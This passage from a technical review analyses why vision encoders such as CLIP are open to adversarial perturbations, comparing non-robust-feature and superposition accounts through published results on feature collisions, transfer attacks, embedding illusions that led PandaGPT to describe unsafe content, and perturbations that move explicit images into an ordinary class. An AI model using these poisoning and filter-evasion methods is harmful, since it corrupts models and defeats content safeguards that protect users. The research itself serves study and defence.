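The size of the divide depends on what the attack tries to change. Li and colleagues perturbed images to disrupt SimCLR's training objective and measured the effect on classification. Attacking the full objective, including SimCLR's random image changes and the extra layers used in training, lowered accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. Accuracy fell to 59.76% when the attack left out the image changes and extra layers, and to 33.20% when it instead pushed an image's embedding as far as possible from its starting point. Attacking the classification loss directly lowered accuracy to 0.78%.

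A feature collision also works on the distance between embeddings, although it moves the embedding towards a chosen point. It may therefore depend less on the training method than an attack on SimCLR's full objective does. Li and colleagues say the distinction between methods is not absolute.

None of the four methods uses text. CLIP trains with a contrastive loss, as SimCLR does, but it also resembles a supervised classifier because it learns from words that people attached to pictures. These results therefore don't settle whether CLIP would share the non-robust features of supervised classifiers.

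### Small parts of meaningful patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of larger patterns, so a pattern that looks like noise to people could still be part of something they recognise. For example, the texture of a dog's nose might be a brittle pattern that predicts "dog" just as well as the dog's shape, which is robust. Springer et al. call such features entangled with robust ones, unlike features that respond to unrelated artifacts of a dataset.

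To test this, Springer and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbed images with random or fixed wrong labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had, so that the classifiers would learn non-robust features. They then rebuilt the ordinary test images by matching their embeddings in an adversarially trained network, which was meant to leave only robust features useful. If non-robust features responded only to separate artifacts, the classifiers should do no better than chance on the rebuilt images. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a range for rebuilt images because the networks used differed in robustness.

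| Test images | Trained on random labels | Trained on fixed labels | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 46.8 | 21.9 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt | 21.4–23.4 | 11.1–14.3 | 10 |
| ImageNet-9, ordinary | 49.2 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet-9, rebuilt | 24.3–31.4 | 21.8–24.4 | 11.1 |

The fixed-label column is the better evidence because its classifiers learned to link robust patterns with the wrong class. Without entanglement, they should score below chance on the rebuilt images. They scored about twice chance on ImageNet-9, a set of small photographs in nine classes, but only slightly above chance on CIFAR-10.

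The conclusion depends on the rebuilt images containing no separate brittle patterns. An adversarially trained network may still use a few of these patterns, especially if its training covered only tiny perturbations, and matching its embedding would copy them into the rebuilt images. The ImageNet-9 scores are hard to dismiss, but they don't measure what share of non-robust features is entangled.

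Springer and colleagues also found signs that ordinary networks share only some of their features. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt using another standard ResNet-50, and 79.9% of those rebuilt using a slightly robust network. They suggest that a large pattern has many small parts that predict the class equally well, so two networks can rely on different parts.

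### Trying a collision on a differently trained encoder

The two accounts differ on whether a collision made with one encoder should work on another. If non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method, a perturbation made with a supervised classifier should barely change CLIP's embedding of the image. Transfer between CLIP encoders would be less surprising, and *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports perturbations that transfer between them.

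If non-robust features are parts of meaningful patterns, the perturbed low-fuel light contains small pieces of what makes a check-engine light recognisable. An encoder trained differently should respond to only some of those pieces, so the collision should partly transfer. It should transfer better if the first encoder was slightly robust, because it would have learned to ignore the most fragile pieces.

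Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon ran a test that included CLIP in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), two years before Li and colleagues' study. They used a ResNet-50 trained with labels to perturb 1,000 ImageNet photographs towards randomly chosen classes, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, and counted how often other networks chose the intended class. CLIP's choice was the class name whose text embedding best matched the image. The robust versions of the ResNet-50 were trained against perturbations of a small total length, given in the table's first column. The table shows the results of their most effective attack, in percent.

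| Training of the ResNet-50 | Eight convolutional networks | Vision transformer trained with labels | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3–77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Robust to a length of 0.1 | 52.5–84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Robust to a length of 1 | 47.2–67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

In the first row, perturbations from a standard classifier almost never worked on CLIP, which seems to support Li and colleagues. But they also rarely worked on the vision transformer trained with labels. CLIP's image encoder was a vision transformer too, so much of the failure could come from the change in architecture.

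The other two rows fit entanglement better. Making the ResNet-50 slightly robust raised the success rate on CLIP from 0.4% to 26.7%, even though the ResNet-50 had never trained on captions, so the two networks must respond to some of the same patterns. Those patterns may be fairly robust, because the limit of 16/255 is twice *Shadowcast*'s and leaves more room to add them.

Springer and colleagues also made feature collisions by perturbing 990 base images, again within 16/255, to match the ResNet-50's embeddings of ten target images. They then measured how similar the resulting pairs were in other networks' embeddings. In CLIP, the average cosine similarity was 0.529 for collisions made with the standard ResNet-50 and reached 0.613 for those made with a slightly robust one. In the vision transformer trained with labels, it rose from 0.066 to 0.206.

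The measurement has no baseline for unperturbed pairs, and CLIP may already give unrelated images fairly similar embeddings, so the 0.529 for CLIP doesn't mean that the standard network's collisions half worked. The increase of 0.084 is more informative because it shows that the choice of source network has a modest effect even when the destination network was trained on captions.

Springer and colleagues suggest that an adversarial example made for one network can change another's answer if the two share just a few very brittle features. A feature collision requires the networks to share many more features, so a perturbation that transfers well enough to cause a wrong label may still leave the image's embedding far from its target.

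Both accounts are compatible with *Shadowcast*'s transferred poisons if the encoders involved all learned from images and captions. Poisons made with a purely supervised encoder would be a better test.

### A geometric explanation that includes CLIP

If the geometry of high-dimensional spaces causes adversarial examples, the training method may matter much less. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked for images that CLIP strongly associates with a given text. They started from random noise and changed the pixels until the cosine similarity between the image and the text reached 0.6. Ordinary photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat".

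Salvatore and colleagues then estimated the number of independent directions in which these images vary. For an encoder that takes 150,528 pixel values, they found more than 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of scene. They argue that a set this large passes close to any image, so a small change is enough to move the image into it. Among 18 classifiers, those with smaller such sets were more robust.

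A string of random letters gave as high an estimate as a meaningful description. No visual pattern could have predicted that string in CLIP's training captions, so predictive features for a specific concept don't seem necessary for CLIP to match an image to a text. However, random noise already varies in every direction, which could account for much of the estimate. The search also had no limit on pixel changes and did not begin with photographs. The result shows that training on captions doesn't prevent the geometry that Salvatore and colleagues describe, but it doesn't show what moves a photograph's embedding when pixel changes are limited to 8/255.

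### Why robust datasets don't make robust models

Ilyas and colleagues built a robust dataset by matching embeddings in an adversarially trained classifier, and their results seemed to show that a network could become robust just by training on the right images. Li and colleagues tested such datasets with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks harder to withstand than PGD alone. One supervised classifier trained on robust images had 14.35% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 12.37% under AutoAttack. In their comparison of training methods, a supervised encoder trained on robust images scored 3.52% under AutoAttack and a SimCLR encoder scored 0.23%.

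Their results also depended on the random changes made to the images during training. Under attacks with a limit on the perturbation's total length, a supervised classifier's accuracy was 8.24% when it was trained without these changes and 20.76% when it was trained on the same images with flips, crops and colour changes.

Crawford and colleagues confirmed the gap on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent.

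| Training | Ordinary images | Attack of 3/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Standard, robust dataset | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |

The robust dataset gives real protection against small perturbations but almost none at the perturbation limit used in *Shadowcast*. Li and colleagues see this as evidence against the theory of non-robust features, because if brittle patterns in the data caused the vulnerability, removing them should have made networks robust. They conclude that the data can't be the only cause and question whether real datasets contain robust features that can be extracted at all.

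Adversarial bugs could explain the gap if adversarial training removes flaws in a network's weights and training on robust images does not. Crawford and colleagues checked this with their ensemble score, which is near 0 when a perturbation affects only the attacked network. At 8/255, 6.4% of successful attacks on the network trained on robust images scored below 0.05. Most attacks therefore changed patterns that separately trained copies of the network also used.

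Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged. A robust pattern can consist of many brittle parts, as Springer and colleagues had proposed. A network trained in the standard way on images that contain the whole pattern can learn to rely on individual parts, because standard training doesn't penalise it for doing so.

To check this, they built a second-order robust dataset by repeating the embedding-matching procedure with the network trained on robust images. If that network relied on robust features, matching its embedding should have produced recognisable traces of the target class. Instead, the new images mostly still looked like their starting images, much like those in the non-robust dataset.

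Crawford and colleagues made this comparison by eye, so it doesn't measure how brittle the features had become. But it agrees with the ensemble scores, and together they make re-emergence a better explanation of the gap than bugs. Crawford and colleagues also concede part of Li and colleagues' argument, writing that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset, so the data alone don't determine whether a network is robust. Re-emergence doesn't account for the poor results of SimCLR and the other self-supervised methods on non-robust images.

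The second-order images are themselves feature collisions. They suggest that collisions can be easy to create for an encoder even if someone has tried to remove brittle patterns from its training images. By the same reasoning, CLIP's vulnerability would depend on its training objective as well as its training data.

### Mistakes on unmodified photographs

All this evidence comes from altered images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for harm from non-robust features in unaltered photographs. They ran a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On 5,002 of them, only the standard network was right, which is the usual pattern, since non-robust features help accuracy overall. But on 2,140 images (4.28%), only the robust network was right. Across 17 robust networks, each compared with a standard one of the same architecture,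 this share ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to "natural jammers", brittle patterns that point to the wrong class. When they filtered out the finest detail, the standard network correctly classified 31.8% of the 2,140 images. The same filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images that both networks had classified correctly.

The recovery is less striking than it looks because the 2,140 images were selected so that the standard network was wrong on all of them, and any change to its answers could only raise its accuracy. Two standard networks would also disagree on some photographs, so natural jammers probably account for only part of the 4.28%. The turnover after cropping may have a similar explanation. Trimming the images by 2% and enlarging them again removed 738 images from the group and added 873 others, which might happen if many of them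 were borderline cases.

The images involved also varied a great deal between networks. Of the images involved for at least one of two architectures, typically less than 15% were involved for both. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that standard networks share only some of their features. The comparison covered only supervised classifiers, so it offers no direct evidence about CLIP.

Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of images in the group with the coarser content of photographs that both networks classified correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the first image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Recombining an image's own fine and coarse content preserved the wrong label 99.9% of the time, so the splitting and merging did not cause the low rate. These patterns seem to work only in combination with the rest of the picture. If this also holds for CLIP,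 pasting the fine detail of a check-engine light onto a low-fuel light would do little to create a collision. PGD avoids this problem because it fits the perturbation to the particular photograph.

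## Evidence from overlapping features inside networks

Experiments with retrained classifiers compare a network's input images with its answers, so they don't show how a faint pattern in the pixels becomes a large change in the embedding. One possible mechanism, from research on the insides of networks, is that networks store so many features in so few dimensions that changing some features disturbs the readings of others.

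### How features come to overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each layer of a network as a space in which every feature has its own direction. They use "feature" more broadly than Ilyas and colleagues do, to mean any property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout, whether or not it helps to predict a label. A layer with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A layer can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes little interference when most features are absent from most images, because overlapping features then rarely appear together.

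Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the cost as a formula. Let feature i have the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and let aᵢ be how strongly the image activates it, so that the layer's activations are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. The rest of the network reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

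The first term is the correct value, and the sum is interference from other features.

Suppose fifty other features each overlap vⱼ by 0.1. An ordinary photograph that fully activates two of them adds 0.2 to the reading for j. A network can ignore this addition by treating low readings as zero. An attacker who raises all fifty by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, the same reading that feature j would produce at full strength, although j is absent and none of the fifty has changed much.

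Goodfellow and colleagues' sum over pixels has the same form, but it does not explain why training would put weight on faint patterns. In the overlapping-features account, the weights are the overlaps between features, which arise because the network stores many features in little space.

### Controlling the overlap in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. Their perturbations were 10% as long as an average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. More data might not help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited training data. In Nakkiran's black and white squares, by contrast, the vulnerability came from memorised label errors.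 Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied the share of features present in each input from 100% to 10%. Networks trained on sparser inputs stored more features and were more vulnerable to adversarial attack, apart from a dip where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

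They then ran the experiment in reverse, training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones trained at the same sparsity. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the ordinary network's average overlap was about twice as large. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as the amount.

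Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. The toy networks are the same size as Gorton and Lewis's, but 30 of the 100 features are strong, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 are faint, with values multiplied by 0.2. The faint features stand in for non-robust ones because a small perturbation can erase them. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

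This outcome follows almost directly from the set-up. By a rough calculation, the attack's budget was five to seven times the largest value a faint feature could take, so an attack could easily overwhelm one. The networks only had to reconstruct their inputs, so none of their features predicts a label, which Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature requires. The experiment shows how non-robust features and superposition could be connected, but not that they are connected this way in an image model.

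### Signs of overlap in real classifiers

Nobody can measure the overlap between features in a real network directly, because nobody has a full list of them. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly, using the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. This error should rise as more features are packed into the layer.

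Gorton and Lewis measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations of ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with attacks of increasing size. The error was smaller for more robust classifiers, whether the autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries at a time. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Another possibility is that adversarial training makes the activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

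Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also begin with a sparse autoencoder, but they count features instead of measuring error. If pᵢ is the share of the total activation that goes to dictionary entry i, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 70% and the others have 10% each, F falls to about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

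They tested several kinds of network on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. When the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, adversarial training could raise F while making the network more robust. When the task was hard or the network was small, F fell. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18s plausibly belong in the second group, since they are fairly small networks trained on 1,000 classes, so the two findings can both be right. But the cases where F rose rule out the simple claim that a network becomes robust by storing fewer features. F also doesn't measure how the features are arranged, and a network could store more of them while keeping the harmful overlaps small.

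### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If attacks exploit interference, the overlaps should predict what a perturbation looks like. Stevinson and colleagues built a task to check this. Each input x lists the evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than k, and gives class c the score w_c·h.

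To change the answer from class s to class t, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores, (w_t − w_s)·h. A change δ in the input moves h by Wδ, so the difference rises by δ·Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). For a given length of δ, the rise is largest when δ points the same way as the vector it multiplies:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The best attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to vᵢ·(w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that evidence.

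Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that each store three classes in two dimensions. In both, class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1); only the direction of class 3 differs. The table shows the best attack from class 1 to class 2.

| Direction of class 3 | Change to evidence for class 1 | For class 2 | For class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
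| (1, −1)/√2 | −1 | +1 | −1.41 |

In the second network, the evidence changes most for a class that is neither the source nor the target of the attack. This change would look like noise to someone who didn't know the network's geometry.

Perturbations found by PGD closely matched the formula. Their average cosine similarity to the predicted direction was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10 and 0.92 with 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. The match is weaker evidence than it appears because the network is linear, so its gradients would follow the formula even if no directions overlapped. Stevinson and colleagues ran a better test by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, which let it store each class at right angles to the others. In 1,000 attempts, they found no perturbation that changed the network's prediction without also changing the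 correct answer. When they kept two dimensions and raised the number of classes from two to eight, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1%.

The same task suggests why attacks transfer between networks. The networks tended to arrange features that often appear together so that they interfere little. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, many arrangements worked equally well, and separately trained networks ended up with different ones. Only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks ended up with nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Stevinson and colleagues also prove that two networks have the same best attacks if a rotation turns the feature directions of one into those of the other.

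Encoders that learn from similar images and captions could share some of their overlaps for the same reason, which would help explain why *Shadowcast*'s poisons partly transfer.

### The same test on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They asked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how far an attack raised or lowered the scores of classes other than its source and target. In one example, a perturbation that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

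When an added narrow layer compressed CIFAR-10's ten classes into 2 dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With 10 dimensions, it was 0.16. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. Training can also have a narrowing effect without an added layer. In that case, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

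These correlations show that overlap shapes an attack, but they don't show that overlap makes the attack possible. Stevinson and colleagues also measured the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

| Dimensions before the class scores | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

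Giving every class its own dimension stopped attacks from succeeding in the toy task but made almost no difference in the transformers, where the narrowest network kept about 20% of its correct answers under attack and the widest about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues present these figures as evidence that attacks don't succeed merely because a narrow layer reduces the network's capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell along with ordinary accuracy while accuracy under attack hardly changed. But the figures also suggest that most of the vulnerability comes from something other than the overlap between class directions.

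### A rival or a complement to non-robust features

Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. In the two-coordinate Gaussian example, the classifier is vulnerable even though its two patterns don't overlap. In their own toy task, by contrast, every number in the input is real evidence for its class, none is fainter than the rest, and the network is vulnerable only because it has too few dimensions.

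The two accounts disagree about what a perturbation contains. Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations look like noise because they change many features that are unrelated to the target but whose directions overlap with its direction. If non-robust features are responsible, the perturbation contains faint versions of patterns that do accompany the target in photographs.

Classifiers trained on mislabelled attacks learned from the perturbations to recognise ordinary photographs, which seems to favour non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis reply that adversarial attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". They don't test this explanation, which also assumes that some of the same features overlap in different networks. Suppose a perturbation aimed at "airplane" consists of traces of fifty unrelated features. A new network that learns to label this mixture "airplane"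 will recognise a real airplane only if the real airplane's features overlap with the mixture in that network too. This could happen if networks trained on similar images develop similar overlaps. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one network, but others learned almost nothing from them. On this account, those perturbations would exploit overlaps peculiar to the network they fooled.

It seems more likely that the two accounts describe parts of one process than that one is wrong. Ordinary training rewards a network for storing faint patterns that help predict labels or captions. Storing so many patterns forces their directions to overlap, which lets an attacker combine small changes to many of them into a large change in one. Elimadi's experiment fits this explanation. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether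 its direction overlaps with those that matter for the decision.

### Which layer the interference arises in

Collisions pose a problem for this mechanism that misclassification doesn't. In the fifty-feature example, the activations move by 1 along vⱼ, so the network reads feature j at full strength. But if the fifty features are otherwise unrelated, the activations also move by about 1.4 at right angles to vⱼ. Their distance from the activations of an image that really contains j therefore grows from 1 to about 1.4. The change would fool a classifier that reads vⱼ, but it would be useless as a poison, because a poison has to reduce that distance.

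So misleading readings from the final embedding can't explain a collision, but interference in an earlier layer can, because the next layer doesn't pass everything on. Suppose that layer subtracts 0.5 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero. Gorton and Lewis describe networks as suppressing small amounts of interference in roughly this way. The reading for j is 1, so 0.5 gets through. Each of the fifty other features has a reading of about 0.3, made up of its own 0.2 and 0.1 of interference from the rest, so none of them gets through. The sideways movement is lost, and the layer's output is exactly what it would be for an image that really contained j, so the two images collide.

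A real collision is harder because it also requires suppressing the features of the low-fuel light, which takes interference of the opposite sign, and doing all this for a great many features at once. But the network has many layers, and Gorton and Lewis argue that the errors compound, because false activations in one layer become inputs that can produce more in the next.

They looked for this by counting the dictionary entries that PGD attacks activated in a ResNet18. The average count rose from 36 for clean images to 40 for attacked ones in the first layer, by 20% to 40% in the middle stages, and from 126 to 351 in the last stage. A single-step attack barely changed the count in the last stage. Compounding would produce this pattern, but an autoencoder trained on natural images might also activate extra entries just because an attacked image is unusual.

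A collision should affect the count differently from the attacks Gorton and Lewis studied, which targeted class labels and so didn't require the last layer to look normal. Sabour and colleagues found that collided embeddings resemble those of natural images, so in a collision the count should rise in the middle layers and return to normal by the last.

### What this means for CLIP

Superposition is more useful to CLIP than to a classifier with a fixed list of classes, because captions can mention almost anything while the pooled embedding has only several hundred numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries trained on an encoder's last layer contain more units that respond to a single concept, as we would expect if many concepts share that layer's dimensions.

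Even small overlaps can matter. In an appendix, Stevinson and colleagues analyse a CLIP encoder using dictionaries of 49,152 directions for layers of 768 dimensions. If a layer stored that many features, their root-mean-square overlap would be at least about 0.036, however they were arranged. An attacker could then add about one unit to the reading by raising 140 features by 0.2 each, if each had a positive overlap of that size with the target. However, researchers choose a dictionary's size in advance, so 49,152 is not a count of CLIP's features.

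The appendix also gives a first look at how small perturbations affect CLIP's internal activations. Stevinson and colleagues changed 10,000 images by at most 0.02 per pixel value, or about 5/255, so that CLIP misclassified them. They then replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Layer replaced | Original images | Attacked images | Images with random noise |
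|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| 2 | 99 | 2 | 98 |
| 5 | 99 | 1 | 98 |
| 8 | 99 | 1 | 98 |
| 11 | 86 | 11 | 85 |

Nearly all the attacks survived reconstruction, even in layer 2, so the autoencoder's dictionary can express whatever the perturbation does to the early layers, despite standard training that didn't include attacks. This is consistent with an attack that works by slightly activating many ordinary features. It isn't strong evidence for interference, because a dictionary with 64 times as many directions as the layer has dimensions might reproduce almost any small change. Stevinson and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and the attacks changed CLIP's choice of class name but weren't designed to match another image's embedding.

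Repeating the study with collided images could show whether the poisons work through interference or non-robust features. If a poisoned image of a low-fuel light contains faint patterns typical of check-engine lights, it should activate features in the early layers that ordinary check-engine photographs also activate. If it works through interference alone, it should activate unrelated features in the early layers and check-engine features only in later ones.

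*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses CLIP's internal features for a different purpose, to defend against typographic attacks, which mislead CLIP with a word such as "tiger" written on a picture. The word is visible, and the attack depends on CLIP reading it.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes an encoder that could be used for a more direct test. Its training forces each image to activate only a few interpretable features, reportedly without loss of performance. If overlap in the embedding makes collisions easy, then collisions should be harder to produce in this encoder than in an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data. If the interference arises in earlier layers, making the embedding sparse may help as little as widening the last layer did in Stevinson and colleagues' transformers.

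## How far small perturbations move CLIP embeddings

Researchers can measure how far small perturbations move an encoder's output without knowing how it stores features. Engstrom and colleagues gave a ratio for this in their 2019 replies to comments. For a layer f, it is

R(f) = E[max ‖f(x′) − f(x₁)‖] / E[‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖]

The numerator is the furthest that a permitted perturbation x′ can move the layer's output for an image x₁, averaged over images. The denominator is the average distance between the outputs for two random images. Engstrom and colleagues call R the robustness of the layer, although a high value means the layer's output is easy to move. They were studying style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, and found that the outputs of early layers in two older networks, VGG16 and AlexNet, were almost as hard to move as those in an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

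A collision requires a shift that is large relative to the embedding's distance from the target. If a perturbation can move the embedding by at most a fraction r of that distance, at least 1 − r of the distance remains, even if the embedding moves straight toward the target. With r at 0.3, at least 70% remains. But a large shift doesn't guarantee a collision, because it may be in the wrong direction. If r is 1 and the embedding moves the full distance at right angles to the direction of the target, it ends up 1.41 times as far away as it started. Remaining distance is a better measure of a collision than the size of the shift because it accounts for direction.

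Many studies of CLIP report the cosine similarity c between embeddings instead. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2c, so the remaining distance is

√((1 − c_after) / (1 − c_before))

Raising the similarity from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore still leaves a third of the distance.

### Images matched to texts

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) perturbed images and sounds to bring their embeddings close to those of randomly chosen texts. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that extend CLIP to sounds. ImageBind also encodes thermal images. The table gives the average similarity to the target text and, in brackets, the remaining distance calculated from it.

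| Budget per pixel value | ImageBind, photographs | AudioCLIP, photographs | ImageBind, thermal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.09 (1.00) | 0.07 (1.00) | 0.05 (1.00) |
| 1/255 | 0.57 (0.68) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.07 (0.99) |
| 4/255 | 0.87 (0.38) | 0.65 (0.61) | 0.17 (0.94) |
| 8/255 | 0.92 (0.29) | 0.73 (0.54) | 0.28 (0.87) |
| 16/255 | 0.96 (0.22) | 0.78 (0.48) | 0.42 (0.78) |
| 32/255 | 0.97 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.45) | 0.56 (0.68) |
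| Image and its true text | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

In ImageBind, a perturbation of 1/255 was enough to make a photograph's cosine similarity to the false text about twice that of real photographs to their true texts. True pairs need not be very similar, because contrastive training rewards the encoder only for scoring the true text above the wrong ones, and the embeddings of photographs and texts stay in separate regions. A photograph in ImageBind is only about 12% closer to its true text than to a random one.

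An attack can change the label long before the embeddings collide. With a perturbation of 1/255, ImageBind assigned 93% of the photographs to the attacker's class, although about two-thirds of the distance between the embeddings remained. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped the attack when the similarity reached 0.26. The labels changed in 98% of cases, but an image generator given the perturbed embeddings almost never produced the target. When they continued to a similarity of 0.37, the generator produced the target 38% of the time.

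Perturbing an image can also change the output of a language model that takes these embeddings as input. Zhang and colleagues perturbed thermal street images so that ImageBind's encoder for ordinary photographs would match them to the text "A criminal with a gun". PandaGPT, which feeds ImageBind's embeddings to a language model, then described something unsafe for about two-thirds of the perturbed images and none of the unperturbed ones.

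Across the three columns, the better an encoder matches images with their true texts, the further an attack of 8/255 moves its images towards false texts. This would make sense if the attack used patterns that the encoder had learned for matching images with texts. But the encoders differ in other ways too. Zhang and colleagues point out that thermal images have one channel instead of three, which gives the attacker fewer values to change.

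Attacks on sounds are harder to explain with predictive patterns. ImageBind never trained on pairs of sounds and texts, yet a small perturbation raised the similarity between a sound and an unrelated text from 0.01 to 0.78, compared with 0.11 for true pairs. ImageBind can't have learned patterns for predicting texts directly from sounds, but it could have learned patterns that connect each of them with images, and the attack could combine these.

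### How far the embedding has moved

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) remeasured the published ImageBind illusions. The embeddings of the same photograph with and without the perturbation had an average similarity of only 0.11. The perturbed photograph's similarity to the target text was 0.72, lower than the 0.96 that Zhang and colleagues report at 16/255. By this measurement, the remaining distance would be about 0.55 instead of 0.22, so the figures in the table may be too favourable to the attack.

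The cosine of 0.11 gives a lower limit on Engstrom and colleagues' ratio, R. It corresponds to a shift of 1.33 for embeddings of length 1. Two random photographs are at most about 1.41 apart on average, because the average cosine between randomly drawn embeddings can't be negative. R is therefore at least 0.94 for ImageBind at the perturbation budget of these illusions. It is probably higher, because the attack wasn't designed to maximise the shift and embeddings of photographs tend to cluster.

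A similarity of 0.11 is also close to the similarity between a photograph and an unrelated text. The perturbation seems to have moved the embedding out of the region that photographs occupy and towards the texts. In the collisions that Sabour and colleagues made, by contrast, the embeddings still looked like those of natural images. Matching images to texts therefore shows that an embedding can move a long way, but not how closely one photograph's embedding can be made to match another's.

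Akbarian and colleagues also passed the images through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. This raised the similarity between the perturbed photographs' embeddings and the original embeddings from 0.11 to 0.82, compared with 0.93 for unperturbed photographs that were rebuilt the same way. Rebuilding therefore removed much of what the attack relied on and kept most of what the encoder uses in an ordinary photograph.

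That result fits adversarial bugs, because removing meaningless noise wouldn't harm an ordinary photograph. But it also fits non-robust features if the autoencoder preserves faint patterns where they occur naturally and removes them where they conflict with the rest of the picture. The similarity of 0.93 also indicates more than negligible damage, since it corresponds to a distance of 0.37 between embeddings of length 1.

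### Images matched to other images

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested an attack closer to a poison. They classified photographs as ordinary, explicit or borderline by giving each the label of the most similar embedding in a labelled collection. They then perturbed each photograph by up to 8/255, *Shadowcast*'s budget, to bring its embedding close to those of 16 photographs from another class. Those 16 were not in the collection, so the attack succeeded only if the perturbed photograph's embedding was most similar to that of a different member of the class.

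The table gives the percentage of photographs that ended up in the attacker's class. DINO is an encoder trained on images without captions or labels.

| Encoder | Explicit to ordinary: before | After | Ordinary to explicit: before | After |
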